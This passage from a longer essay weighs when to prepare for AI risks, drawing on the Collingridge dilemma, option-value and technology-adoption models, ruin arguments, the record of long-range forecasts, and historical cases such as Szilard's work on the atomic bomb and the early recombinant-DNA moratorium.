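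The case for starting early depends partly on how long the work takes. Suppose a piece of safety research needs eight years, and dangerous systems are equally likely to arrive at any time between 5 and 20 years from now. Researchers who start today have an 80% chance of finishing in time. If they wait five years for better evidence, the chance falls to 47%. However, waiting wouldn't lower their chance if what they learned in those five years let them do the work in three. Bengio is more worried about governments, which take years to write and apply rules and can't speed up much by studying a better model.

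### Preparing for the wrong thing

In his *FAQ*, Bengio raised the usual objection that no one could have worked out safety rules for airplanes before the Wright brothers. He replied that he "used to think exactly like this", but that with over 100 million people using ChatGPT, AI was well past that stage. He also gave examples of controls that didn't require knowing a technology's exact form, such as international rules on biological agents that apply regardless of the pathogen.

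He conceded that the problem doesn't go away entirely, and cited the *Collingridge dilemma*, named after the writer David Collingridge. Early in a technology's life, people can change its course easily but don't know what needs changing. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it and its course is hard to change. Preparing early means acting before people know what needs changing, while the build-and-learn approach means waiting until they know, when change is harder.

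Preparing early can waste effort and, worse, bring about what it was supposed to prevent. In April 2023 the blog Marginal Revolution carried a passage by Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace of LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI gather. They wrote that alignment ideas and the communities around them had "played a pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that they would feel better about a world in which none of the three existed, though they were quite uncertain. Cowen, who was pleased with the companies, concluded that the "Doomsters" were the greatest accelerationists of all. He also predicted that the more people talk about doom, the more control over AI will pass to the national security establishment, which probably isn't what those people want.

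This is the most damaging evidence against early preparation in the exchange, because it comes from people who favour it. It applies mainly to warnings that inspired people to build AI themselves, and much less to the study of how to make AI safe. But the people who gave the early warnings did not foresee which effect their warnings would have. LeCun made a related complaint in April 2023, saying that slowing research only reduces "the knowledge that we could actually use" to make AI safer. A pause on building large systems could reduce that knowledge, but extra safety research would not.

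### Warnings that seem to fail

People who warn early will often warn too early, and they lose credibility each time nothing happens. Alexander addressed this problem in a later essay on Astral Codex Ten, where he criticized what he called the generalized anti-caution argument. In his example, a doctor warns that an experimental drug may not be safe. The users take 100 mg and are fine. They then take 250 mg and later 500 mg, despite the doctor's warnings, and are fine both times. They decide that the doctor is a fraud, take 1,000 mg and die. Alexander thinks critics of AI safety reason in the same way when they say that people worried about models trained with 10²³ operations, then 10²⁴, and are now worried about 10²⁵.

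Several readers objected that the example assumes what it needs to prove. Everyone agrees that a large enough dose of a drug will kill, but people dispute whether a large enough AI will. One reader asked how many safe doses it would take before the doctor should admit being wrong.

Another reader answered with a calculation. Suppose you are 99% sure that something will happen within the next 1,000 days, with each day equally likely. If it doesn't happen on the first day, your confidence should hardly change, but if it still hasn't happened after 990 days, your confidence should have fallen to about 50%. The table extends the example to someone who began at 10%.

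| Days passed without the event | Belief that it will still happen, starting from 99% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 10% |
| 500 | 98% | 5% |
| 900 | 91% | 1% |
| 990 | 50% | 0.1% |

Failed warnings are therefore evidence, but they should lower a confident believer's estimate that the event will ever happen very slowly, and a doubter's much faster in proportion. This helps explain why the two sides react so differently to the same quiet years. Counterintuitively, the believer's estimate of the danger on the next day rises from 0.1% on the first day to 5% on day 991, even though the chance that the event will ever happen has halved. The users in Alexander's story assumed the opposite, that each safe dose made the next, larger one safer.

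The calculation works only because it fixes the range at 1,000 days. Nobody knows the equivalent range for AI, or even whether to measure it in years, computation or training data, as someone conceded in a reply in the same discussion. A forecaster who says that AI will become dangerous before 10³⁰ operations can lose credibility as models approach that size without becoming dangerous. If the forecaster names no limit, they can extend the range after every safe model, and sceptics then have no reason to treat the next warning as better than the last.

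## When it is better to wait and learn, and when to act early

The dilemma that Bengio cited comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge of the University of Aston. He wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies*). In one of his examples, people in 1908 could easily have changed how they built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution that followed.

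Collingridge proposed several remedies for his dilemma, though Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later writers often cite the dilemma without engaging closely with the rest of his work. He advised people to choose technologies they can correct cheaply, keep several alternatives open, and prefer designs that still perform tolerably after a mistake. A system made of many small units, for example, leaves more choices than one that relies on a few very large plants.

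Experience since 1980 suggests that the dilemma is real but often manageable. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, governments have done well when a technology was new but harmed people in a familiar way, such as through a known pollutant. They have also done well when a small number of expert operators could build precautions into their equipment and routines, as in civil aviation. They have had more trouble with newly discovered kinds of harm, with harms that depend on how people respond to an invention, and with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities." AI seems to belong mostly among these harder cases.

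Whether to act early or late depends on how much people stand to lose and how they would find out about the danger, so the dilemma doesn't settle the question.

### A two-period example

Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that it turns out to be harmful in the second period, in which case it yields nothing in that period and does 100 of permanent damage. Never building it is worth 0. Building it now is worth

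10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = 10 + 8 − 20 = −2.

Now suppose that people who wait one period learn for free whether the technology is harmful. They lose the first 10, but they build only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. On these assumptions they should wait. Other assumptions lead to other answers:

| Assumption | Best choice | Value | Who reasons roughly this way |
|---|---|---|---|
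| The damage is permanent, and waiting reveals the danger | Wait | 8 | Supporters of a pause |
| People can stop the harm at a cost of 15 | Build now | 10 + 8 − 3 = 15 | LeCun |
| Only use reveals the danger, and a trial at one tenth scale does a tenth of the damage | Run the trial | 1 + 8 − 2 = 7 | OpenAI, on iterative deployment |
| Only use reveals the danger, and even the trial can do the full damage | Don't build | 0 (the trial is worth 1 + 8 − 20 = −11) | Yudkowsky |
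| Someone else will build it anyway, and the damage reaches everyone | Build now | −2 (waiting is worth 8 − 20 = −12) | Cowen |

People can therefore agree on the size and probability of the danger and still disagree completely about what to do. LeCun and Yudkowsky would not agree on the 20%, but even if they did, they would disagree about whether anyone could stop the harm.

The last row describes a race. Building now loses 2, but that is better than waiting while someone else builds and does the damage. If everybody could agree to wait, waiting would be worth 8 again. Cowen's conclusion therefore depends heavily on his prediction that countries won't cooperate.

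Preparation can also improve the choices available. Suppose research during the first period would cut the cost of stopping the harm from 100 to 15. Building now would then be worth 15 minus the cost of the research, which is better than waiting if the research costs less than 7. This is the case for doing safety research while building, though it assumes the research will succeed.

### Option value

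Waiting has value in the first row only because people learn something. If they still knew no more in the second period, building would be worth 8 − 20 = −12, so they would not build, and waiting would be worth 0. The difference between the value of waiting with learning and without it, here 8 − 0 = 8, is the *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open until people know more.

Two papers introduced the idea to environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, called it "quasi-option value" and applied it to developments that permanently destroy a natural environment. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even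 if they don't mind taking risks.

The example shows why. Let *p* be the chance that the technology is harmful, so that building now is worth 20 − 110*p*. A planner who ignores the prospect of learning compares this with 0 and builds if *p* is below about 18%. A planner who expects to learn compares it with waiting, which is worth 10 − 10*p*, and builds only if *p* is below 10%. When *p* is between 10% and about 18%, the prospect of learning is the only reason to wait.

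Below 10%, the option still has value, but not enough to make up for losing a period's benefit. Arrow and Fisher accepted that an action can be worth taking even if it is irreversible, in a passage quoted in *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985). Irreversibility lowers the benefits, which planners then weigh against the costs in the usual way.

The argument can also count against restrictions. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy may be irreversible too. If a ban breaks up research teams and drives an industry abroad, a government may be unable to bring them back if it later learns that the technology was safe. This is one reason to prefer a temporary pause to a permanent ban. Because some options are easier to reverse than others, the argument also partly answers Sunstein's objection that precaution forbids every option.

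Economists soon noticed that people don't always learn by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann distinguished *dependent learning*, where people have to develop something to get the information, from *independent learning*, where the information comes from elsewhere. An oil company has to drill exploratory wells to learn whether there is enough oil off the California coast, but biologists can study whether a forest's plants have medicinal uses without cutting the forest down. Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was often the more relevant case for environmental damage, but added that someone still has to do the research. Likewise, a pause on AI would have little option value if nobody studied AI during it.

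Under dependent learning, a planner also needs to know how much development it takes to learn anything. The trial in the third row is worth 7 because it always reveals the danger. If it reveals a real danger only with probability *r*, and people go on to full scale whenever they see no problem, the trial is worth −11 + 18*r*. It is worth running only if *r* is above 61%, because a less reliable trial would too often lead people to spread a dangerous technology.

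### Two models of AI adoption

Two economic models of AI reach nearly opposite recommendations, largely because one assumes independent learning and the other dependent learning.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that speeds up growth but might bring a disaster. Their numerical example assumes a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. They doubled the roughly 10% that AI experts gave in a survey about existential risk, to include lesser misuses as well. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average and does damage worth between one and five times the gross output of each sector using the technology. Half of those sectors cannot switch back. Society learns about the risk as time passes, whether or not it uses the technology.

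Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that none is coming. On these assumptions, the probability they assign to a disaster falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. The best policy is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

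Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should spread more slowly. The damage grows with the technology's power, and when future output is growing quickly, a short delay sacrifices little output by comparison. The size of the effect depends heavily on their discount rate of 4% a year. At that rate, permanent damage that grows at 2.6% a year adds up to about 71 times its first-year amount, while damage that grows at 3.8% adds up to 500 times. If the growth rate reached 4%, the sum would be infinite. The result also reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefit, because faster growth is then a reason to adopt sooner.

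Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that Acemoglu and Lensman recommend delay because they assume "lab learning", in which people discover harms without using the technology. In his own two-period model, people discover harm only through use, and the chance of discovering it equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. Let *b* be the benefit per period of full adoption, *d* the damage per period if AI is harmful, μ the probability that it is, and δ the weight of the second period relative to the first. If people can withdraw AI after seeing harm, adopting it fully at once is worth

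*b* − μ*d* + δ(1 − μ)*b*.

The first two terms are the expected result of the first period, and the last is the benefit of continuing if no harm appears. The total is positive when μ is below (1 + δ)*b*/(*d* + δ*b*). (Gans's 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, apparently by mistake.) Suppose the damage is four times the benefit and δ is 0.9. Someone who could learn nothing from using AI would refuse it if the chance of harm were above 25%, but someone who could learn should accept a chance of up to 39%, because they can stop after the first period if harm appears.

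When people cannot withdraw AI, Gans gets a more mixed result. He calls a planner optimistic if the expected benefit exceeds the expected damage, and pessimistic otherwise. The table shows how being able to learn affects early adoption, compared with having no way to learn.

| | People can withdraw AI | People cannot withdraw AI |
|---|---|---|
| They learn by using it | Faster | Slower for an optimist; faster, if anything, for a pessimist |
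| They learn in the lab | No change | Slower for an optimist; no change for a pessimist |

An optimist who would otherwise adopt AI everywhere holds back in case it proves harmful, while a pessimist who would otherwise refuse it altogether may try a little in case it proves safe.

Both papers use schools as an example. Acemoglu and Lensman worry that schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots after finding that they harm learning. Gans points out that no laboratory can show what chatbots will do to education as a whole, since students may lose motivation but also gain a personal tutor. Both could be right, in which case a trial in a few schools looks better than a ban or a national rollout. Acemoglu and Lensman also say that early adoption might teach people about misuse, which could justify experiments in a few sectors. Gans makes a rather pessimistic assumption about small trials, that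 one covering a tenth of the economy would have only a one-in-ten chance of revealing harm. Under that assumption, with the payoffs of the two-period example above and permanent damage, no trial of any size would be worth running.

People don't always discover a technology's harms quickly by using it, either. In an article for Business & Finance, Gans gave the example of Thomas Midgley, who invented leaded petrol and the refrigerant Freon. Freon belongs to a group of chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but people learned this only after using them for decades.

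Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, describe a way to act early and still learn. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. The company may care less about the harm than society does, or capture more of the gains, and it may know more than the regulator. They prove that the best policy for the worst case is a limit on how far the technology can grow in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. If the company knows only what the regulator knows, the limit keeps it from going further than the regulator would choose. If it knows more and decides to go slower, society benefits from its caution too. But to set the right limit, the regulator must work out what it would do if it controlled the technology itself, and for that it needs to know how large the harm could be.

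None of these models fits AI catastrophe well, because in each of them people survive the harm and can respond to it. Gans was mainly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and Acemoglu and Lensman measured damage in lost output, which they say may not suit existential risk. Their models also leave out the fact that people can't forget discoveries. *Robust Technology Regulation*, an earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, treats research itself as irreversible: "once we have learnt to build bombs, we will always know how to." On that view, keeping a system in the laboratory does not fully preserve the option of never having it.

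### Ruin and repeated risks

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014), the writer Nassim Taleb and four co-authors use the word *ruin* for harms that nobody recovers from. Their usual illustration is a gambler who loses everything and so can't return to the game. A risk of ruin that looks reasonable once will look just as reasonable the next time, but the risks add up. Someone who takes an independent 1% risk of ruin 50 times has a 60.5% chance of surviving (0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605). After 500 times, the chance is below 1%.

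Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. They regard the harm as infinite, so no finite benefit can justify even a tiny chance of it. They would require anyone proposing an action that might carry such a risk to show with near certainty that it is safe. But they limit this rule to harm that can spread through a whole system. They would not apply it to small amounts of nuclear power, because an accident does mostly local damage. They would apply it to genetically modified crops, which can spread and crossbreed with wild plants.

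Treating extinction as an infinite harm doesn't help anyone choose between two courses that could each lead to it. If AI might cause extinction but might also prevent a pandemic from causing it, then developing AI and forgoing it both carry an infinite expected loss, and the only way to decide is to compare the probabilities. The calculation about repeated risks is more useful because it doesn't depend on treating the harm as infinite.

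It does depend on the risks being independent. A 1% estimate can mean quite different things:

| What the 1% means | Chance of surviving 50 uses | Risk of the next use for those who survive |
|---|---|---|
| Each use has a separate 1% chance of causing ruin | 60.5% | 1% |
| There is a 10% chance that the technology is dangerous, in which case each use has a 10% chance of causing ruin | 90.1% | 0.006% |
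| There is a 1% chance that the technology is certain to cause ruin on first use | 99% | 0% |

In the last two rows, one unknown fact about the technology affects every use, so each safe use is evidence that the next will be safe. People learn this way in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. This shared uncertainty also limits a claim by Taleb and colleagues that people who doubt a scientific model should be more cautious, because doubt makes extreme outcomes more likely. The claim is true when people are unsure how large a shock could be. But if they are unsure about a risk that is the same for every use, and their average estimate of it is 1%, they are more likely to survive a long series of uses than if they knew the risk was exactly 1%.

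This reassurance applies only when people repeat the same thing. Fifty conversations with one AI model are much closer to that than fifty successive models, each more capable than the last. Successive models are more like the rising doses in Alexander's drug example. Their risks are not fully independent either, because the models share training methods and developers can correct faults between one model and the next. If the risk falls quickly enough from model to model, the total risk stays limited. For example, if the first model carries a 1% risk and each later model carries half the risk of the one before, the chance of surviving all of them is about 98%, however many there are.

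Dependence between failures can also increase the danger. Suppose 50 companies each use their own AI system, and each system has an independent 1% chance of a serious failure. The chance that at least one fails is about 40%, but the others will probably keep working. If all 50 companies use copies of one system with a shared flaw, the chance of failure may be only 1%, but they could all fail at once. The second arrangement may be more dangerous when people can recover from failures one at a time. Taleb and colleagues make a similar point about the 2008 financial crisis, when banks had become so interconnected that a shock to one part of the banking system spread to the rest.

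What counts as taking the risk again also matters. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, separates *state risk*, which builds up each month a dangerous system is in use, from *step risk*, which comes with each increase in capability. Slowing AI development doesn't reduce the number of steps, and it adds months of exposure at each level. So in Gan's model, slowing down reduces danger only if people use the extra time to learn enough about safety to offset the longer exposure.

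### Which work should come early

People who decide to prepare must still choose what to do first. In July 2014, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that some work to reduce such risks is worth much more if people do it early, while other work is worth more later.

Ord's reason for waiting is what he calls *nearsightedness*. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years on the safety of self-improving AI may find that another risk mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. He thought that specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

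He gave four reasons to do other kinds of work early:

- *Course setting.* The longer a group goes in the wrong direction, the more effort it wastes, so it should work out the right direction first.
- *Self-improvement.* People who train early have more years in which to use their skills.
- *Growth.* People can invest money or recruit others, and Ord thought an hour spent recruiting early might lead to a hundred hours of later work.
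- *Serial depth.* Some research has to go through many stages in order, like the storeys of a skyscraper, and adding people at the end won't speed it up much.

Ord was least sure about serial depth, because he didn't know how many years ahead such research would have to start. He guessed that early work on either direction or growth could plausibly be worth ten times as much as the same work done later. He advised spending the next decade mainly on strategy, skills and recruitment, and leaving most research on specific risks for later decades.

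His argument about growth assumes that the people recruited will reduce the risk. He warned that a movement that grows too quickly might change its values or collapse, but Habryka and Pace describe a different problem. In their account, alignment ideas helped to inspire three leading AI companies, so early growth strengthened the activity that many in the movement feared.

Ord's schedule also depended on a survey in which the median expert gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading AI researcher by 2050. That left 25 to 35 years before most of the risk from AI, long enough for nearsightedness to matter a great deal. If the time is shorter, his reasoning favours moving to specific research sooner, because people can see the threat more clearly and new recruits have fewer years to contribute.

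Gan's model covers the other extreme, an 18-month period in which AI advances from automating coding to outperforming the best human experts. In his main scenario, a company should put more into safety research early on, relative to the computing power it gives its customers, because what it learns then reduces the danger for the rest of the period. With a moderate budget, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a lower-risk version. Gan calculated these figures from assumed risks, so they don't estimate the real danger. He also assumes that safety research reduces the danger, whereas Ord's main worry in 2014 was that people would spend years on the wrong problem.

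Even in 2014, Ord made exceptions for some specific research. He thought people might need to do it early to find out whether a risk was credible, to interest academics, or to keep a movement from becoming too abstract to survive. In each case he valued the research mainly for guiding or increasing later work, and less for directly reducing risk.

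## How well earlier technologies were foreseen, and what early action achieved

Ord advised people to leave most specific research for later because they see distant threats poorly. How poorly they see them is partly an empirical question. Many forecasts from the 1940s to the 1990s can now be checked against what happened, and on a few occasions scientists have acted on a danger before anyone had observed it.

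### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) reviewed the record of forecasts made ten years or more ahead. Muehlhauser had moved from the Singularity Institute to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that relied on such forecasts. He found a few studies that had graded large collections of them and paid the researchers behind one to do a follow-up, but he concluded that he could learn little from any of this work.

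Some old forecasts are hard to grade because they are vague. Forecasters wrote in 1964 that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", but they didn't say what would count, so nobody can say whether they were right. A precise forecast can be roughly right and still be graded as wrong. One from 1972 put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. The true figure was about 370, so a strict grader would mark the forecast wrong, although it overestimated the rise since 1972 by only about a quarter.

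Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Someone whose predictions come true half the time has done well if they claimed to be 50% sure of each, but badly if they claimed 90%. A high score also means little unless we know how hard the predictions were, since anyone can do well by predicting that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years. Muehlhauser found few studies that compared forecasters with a simple method, such as extending the existing trend. He also found few signs that anyone had planned to check the forecasts, so forecasters had little reason to try hard.

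### Two verdicts on the futurists

Cowen has asked how well past thinkers predicted the future, if one doesn't look only at those who became famous for being right. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, took up the question in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because people remember them for their science fiction, not for their accuracy. He hired the firm Arb Research, which collected about a third of their non-fiction, extracted hundreds of predictions and graded them. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb gave them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions.

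The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky gives the first two percentages for each writer, and the other two are calculated from his counts.

| | All predictions | What technology could do | How it would affect the economy or culture | All, counting unclear cases and near misses as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% of 52 | 73% of 15 | 32% of 37 | 35% of 66 |
| Clarke | 47% of 277 | 51% of 167 | 40% of 110 | 40% of 325 |
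| Heinlein | 32% of 60 | 41% of 34 | 19% of 26 | 28% of 67 |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, with a manned expedition in preparation. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky thought Asimov's record of predictions was impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad. He argued that if novelists could do this well with casual guesses, people should take seriously the more careful forecasts made about AI.

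The programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict in the same year. He started from Wikipedia's list of futurists and found that Ray Kurzweil had been right 7% of the time, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. The others' predictions were too vague, too few or too distant to score. Luu also assessed some people he remembered as having good records, including the software engineer Steve Yegge, who got about half of nine predictions right, most of them covering five to ten years. Luu admits that choosing people from memory could bias the comparison.

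The two verdicts differ partly because Karnofsky and Luu looked at different people, but the grading also matters a great deal. A business partner of Kurzweil's credited him with 86% accuracy, citing a list of predictions on Wikipedia. Luu checked the same list and got the 7% figure. Volunteers also graded Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019, and Karnofsky reported that the false or weakly false ones outnumbered the true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. Luu averaged the volunteers' grades for each prediction and found that only 3 of 105 were plainly true.

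Luu also objected to some of Arb's grades. Arb had marked one passage "unambiguously right" although it consisted of questions about what computers might do to professional sports. Arb also seems to have made mistakes in the other direction. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner." A reader of Karnofsky's essay on LessWrong noticed that Arb had marked this wrong, although Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961.

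A hit rate alone is therefore weak evidence of foresight. The economist Bryan Caplan reports that he has won all 23 of his bets, which Luu attributes mostly to betting against people who made wild claims. Picking such bets takes good judgement, but it would not help anyone foresee a large change. Karnofsky concedes that he has no numerical standard for a good record and that his verdict is a judgement call.

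Overconfident forecasters can still know something useful. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the best-known works of professional futurism, and later graders judged about 45% of its forecasts accurate. Muehlhauser read the two as claiming to be 90% to 95% sure, and so called them grossly overconfident. Karnofsky answered that being right 45% of the time about interesting questions is still useful to someone who knows that rate. A government, for example, can decide to prepare for something without being certain that it will happen.

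Luu thinks poor forecasters apply one or two big ideas to every subject and seldom study their own mistakes, while better ones know a subject in detail. This applies to those who warn of harm as well as those who promise benefits. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. When this didn't happen, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s". Luu looked briefly at other pessimists and concluded that they had been no more accurate than the optimists.

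Arb's grades are also consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a technology's social effects are harder to foresee than its capabilities. All three writers predicted capabilities better than social effects, and together they were right about 51% of the time on capabilities and 35% on effects. *Futurism's Track Record* reports a similar impression, formed by one writer after tracking down many past technology predictions, that futurists judged fairly well what would become feasible but expected it too soon and showed little ability to foresee its long-term social consequences.

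### Cost trends

Luu blames many of Kurzweil's errors on his faith in exponential growth. A more careful way to extend a trend is to measure it first and estimate how far off the forecast is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015) did this in *How predictable is technological progress?* for the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and dozens of industrial chemicals.

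They assume that the logarithm of a technology's cost, *y*, changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ.

Here μ is the trend, which is negative when the cost is falling, and *n*ₜ is the shock, with standard deviation *K*. Statisticians call this a *random walk with drift*. The cost does not tend to return to its old path after a shock, so next year's change starts from this year's cost.

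To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond average the last *m* yearly changes and continue at that rate. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. The estimated trend may differ from the true one, and this error grows in proportion to τ. The shocks also accumulate, though they partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of τ. The average squared error, measured in units of *K*², is

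(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (τ + τ²/*m*).

With five yearly changes to learn from, this comes to 2.4 for a one-year forecast and 200 for a twenty-year forecast. The typical error is the square root of this figure, so it grows about ninefold. With sixteen yearly changes, the twenty-year figure falls to 52, which halves the typical error.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by *hindcasting*, which means forecasting from a past date with only the data available then and comparing the forecast with what happened. They made 6,391 such forecasts, for horizons of up to twenty years. The errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size, because a good year for a technology tends to follow another good year. With one extra parameter to allow for this, the model fitted well at nearly all horizons. At horizons beyond eleven years, costs fell a little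 more slowly than forecast.

They then applied the model to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been getting about 10% cheaper each year. They gave a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013. Their formula gives a middle forecast for 2030 of about $0.15 in 2013 dollars, with a 95% range from about $0.02 to $1.20. The range is wide, but a buyer or a government can plan with it, and experience with many other technologies supports its width.

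The method has limits. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster partway through that period could not have known which to drop. They also found that the faster a technology improved, the more erratic its costs were, so forecasts are least certain for the technologies that improve fastest.

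A cost trend also does not show what people will do with the cheaper product. Dixon was roughly right that telephone lines would become much cheaper, but he wrongly concluded that people would have many of them at home.

### Predicting nuclear weapons and borders

Philip Tetlock asked specialists for long-range political forecasts in 1988 and 1997, and the last of these came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) graded them in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They gave the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about border changes and secession.

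The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The "base rate" column shows the scores of an imaginary forecaster who knew in advance what share of the changes would happen but not where. Nobody could have known that share at the time.

| Subject and horizon | Always predicting no change | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
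| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over 25 years, proliferation experts gave countries that became declared nuclear powers an average probability of 72% of doing so, and countries that didn't an average of 9%. Non-experts gave 52% and 13%. The experts' forecasts above 50% were also wrong less often, 23% of the time compared with 45% for non-experts. Expertise made no difference in forecasts about borders.

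So some people could make useful forecasts 25 years ahead, which Tetlock had once doubted. But the evidence is thin. Every "yes" on nuclear weapons was for India, Pakistan or North Korea, and the statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as if they were separate cases. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, and they admit to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history."

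Their questions about nuclear war are closer to the problem of AI catastrophe. In 1997 the proliferation experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, while non-experts put it at 13%. No such attack happened, so the experts scored better. Until a catastrophe occurs, the best scores go to whoever thought it least likely. Expertise didn't help over longer horizons either, because experts and non-experts gave almost the same chance of nuclear war within a century, 40% and 42%.

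### Szilard and the atomic bomb

Even when people foresee a danger correctly, they may not know what to do about it. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, then the leading nuclear physicist, said that anyone who expected power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, read a report of the speech in London. Later that month he thought of a way to get that power. If a neutron could break up a nucleus and release two more neutrons, each of those could break up another nucleus, and the number of nuclei breaking up would double at every step. About eighty doublings are enough to split a kilogram of uranium.

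Szilard saw that this could make a bomb, and in 1934 he applied for a patent. Grace pointed out in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that a patent usually makes an invention more public. Szilard avoided this by assigning his patent to the British Admiralty, which kept it secret.

Szilard had the right mechanism, but he suspected the wrong materials, first beryllium and later indium. By December 1938 he had almost given up, and he told the Admiralty that it no longer needed to keep the patent secret. A few weeks later he learned that chemists in Berlin had split uranium, and he hurriedly withdrew the letter. His failure to find the right material sooner may have been lucky. According to Physics World, he was later glad that he had not begun his search in Britain, because success might have given Germany the bomb first.

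In early 1939 Szilard asked other physicists to stop publishing results about chain reactions. Enrico Fermi agreed reluctantly, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published two papers that spring, showing that uranium releases several neutrons when it splits. Within days of the second, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about the possibility of an explosive. Secrecy worked better in 1940, when Fermi withheld his finding that pure graphite absorbs very few neutrons. German physicists measured graphite that wasn't pure enough and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this held them back.

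But Szilard also persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, warning that Germany might build a bomb. Physics World credits the letter with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project, although British calculations in 1941 probably did more to start the full programme.

*Are you really in a race?* argues that the race with Germany to build an atomic bomb rested on a mistake, because the Nazis decided against a comparable project in 1942, and that it mainly sped up a dangerous technology. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, but by the end of 1944 Allied investigators had good evidence that Germany had no bomb. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project for that reason. In July 1945 Szilard collected about seventy signatures on a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms, but it never reached President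 Truman.

Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews a report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis on why the scientists had so little influence over the bomb. Langosco doubts the report's strongest conclusion, that people must hold power themselves to affect such decisions reliably, but accepts that they need to understand the institutions they want to influence.

People have cited Szilard as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology years ahead and reduced the risk. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a 72-page study by Katja Grace that checks this story. It is largely true that he foresaw the technology, but doubtful that he reduced the risk, because the secrecy around nuclear research came late and leaked, and the letter to Roosevelt helped to create the weapon he feared.

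### Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to insert genes from a monkey virus that caused tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments. They acknowledged that the risk was unproven, since there was little data on it.

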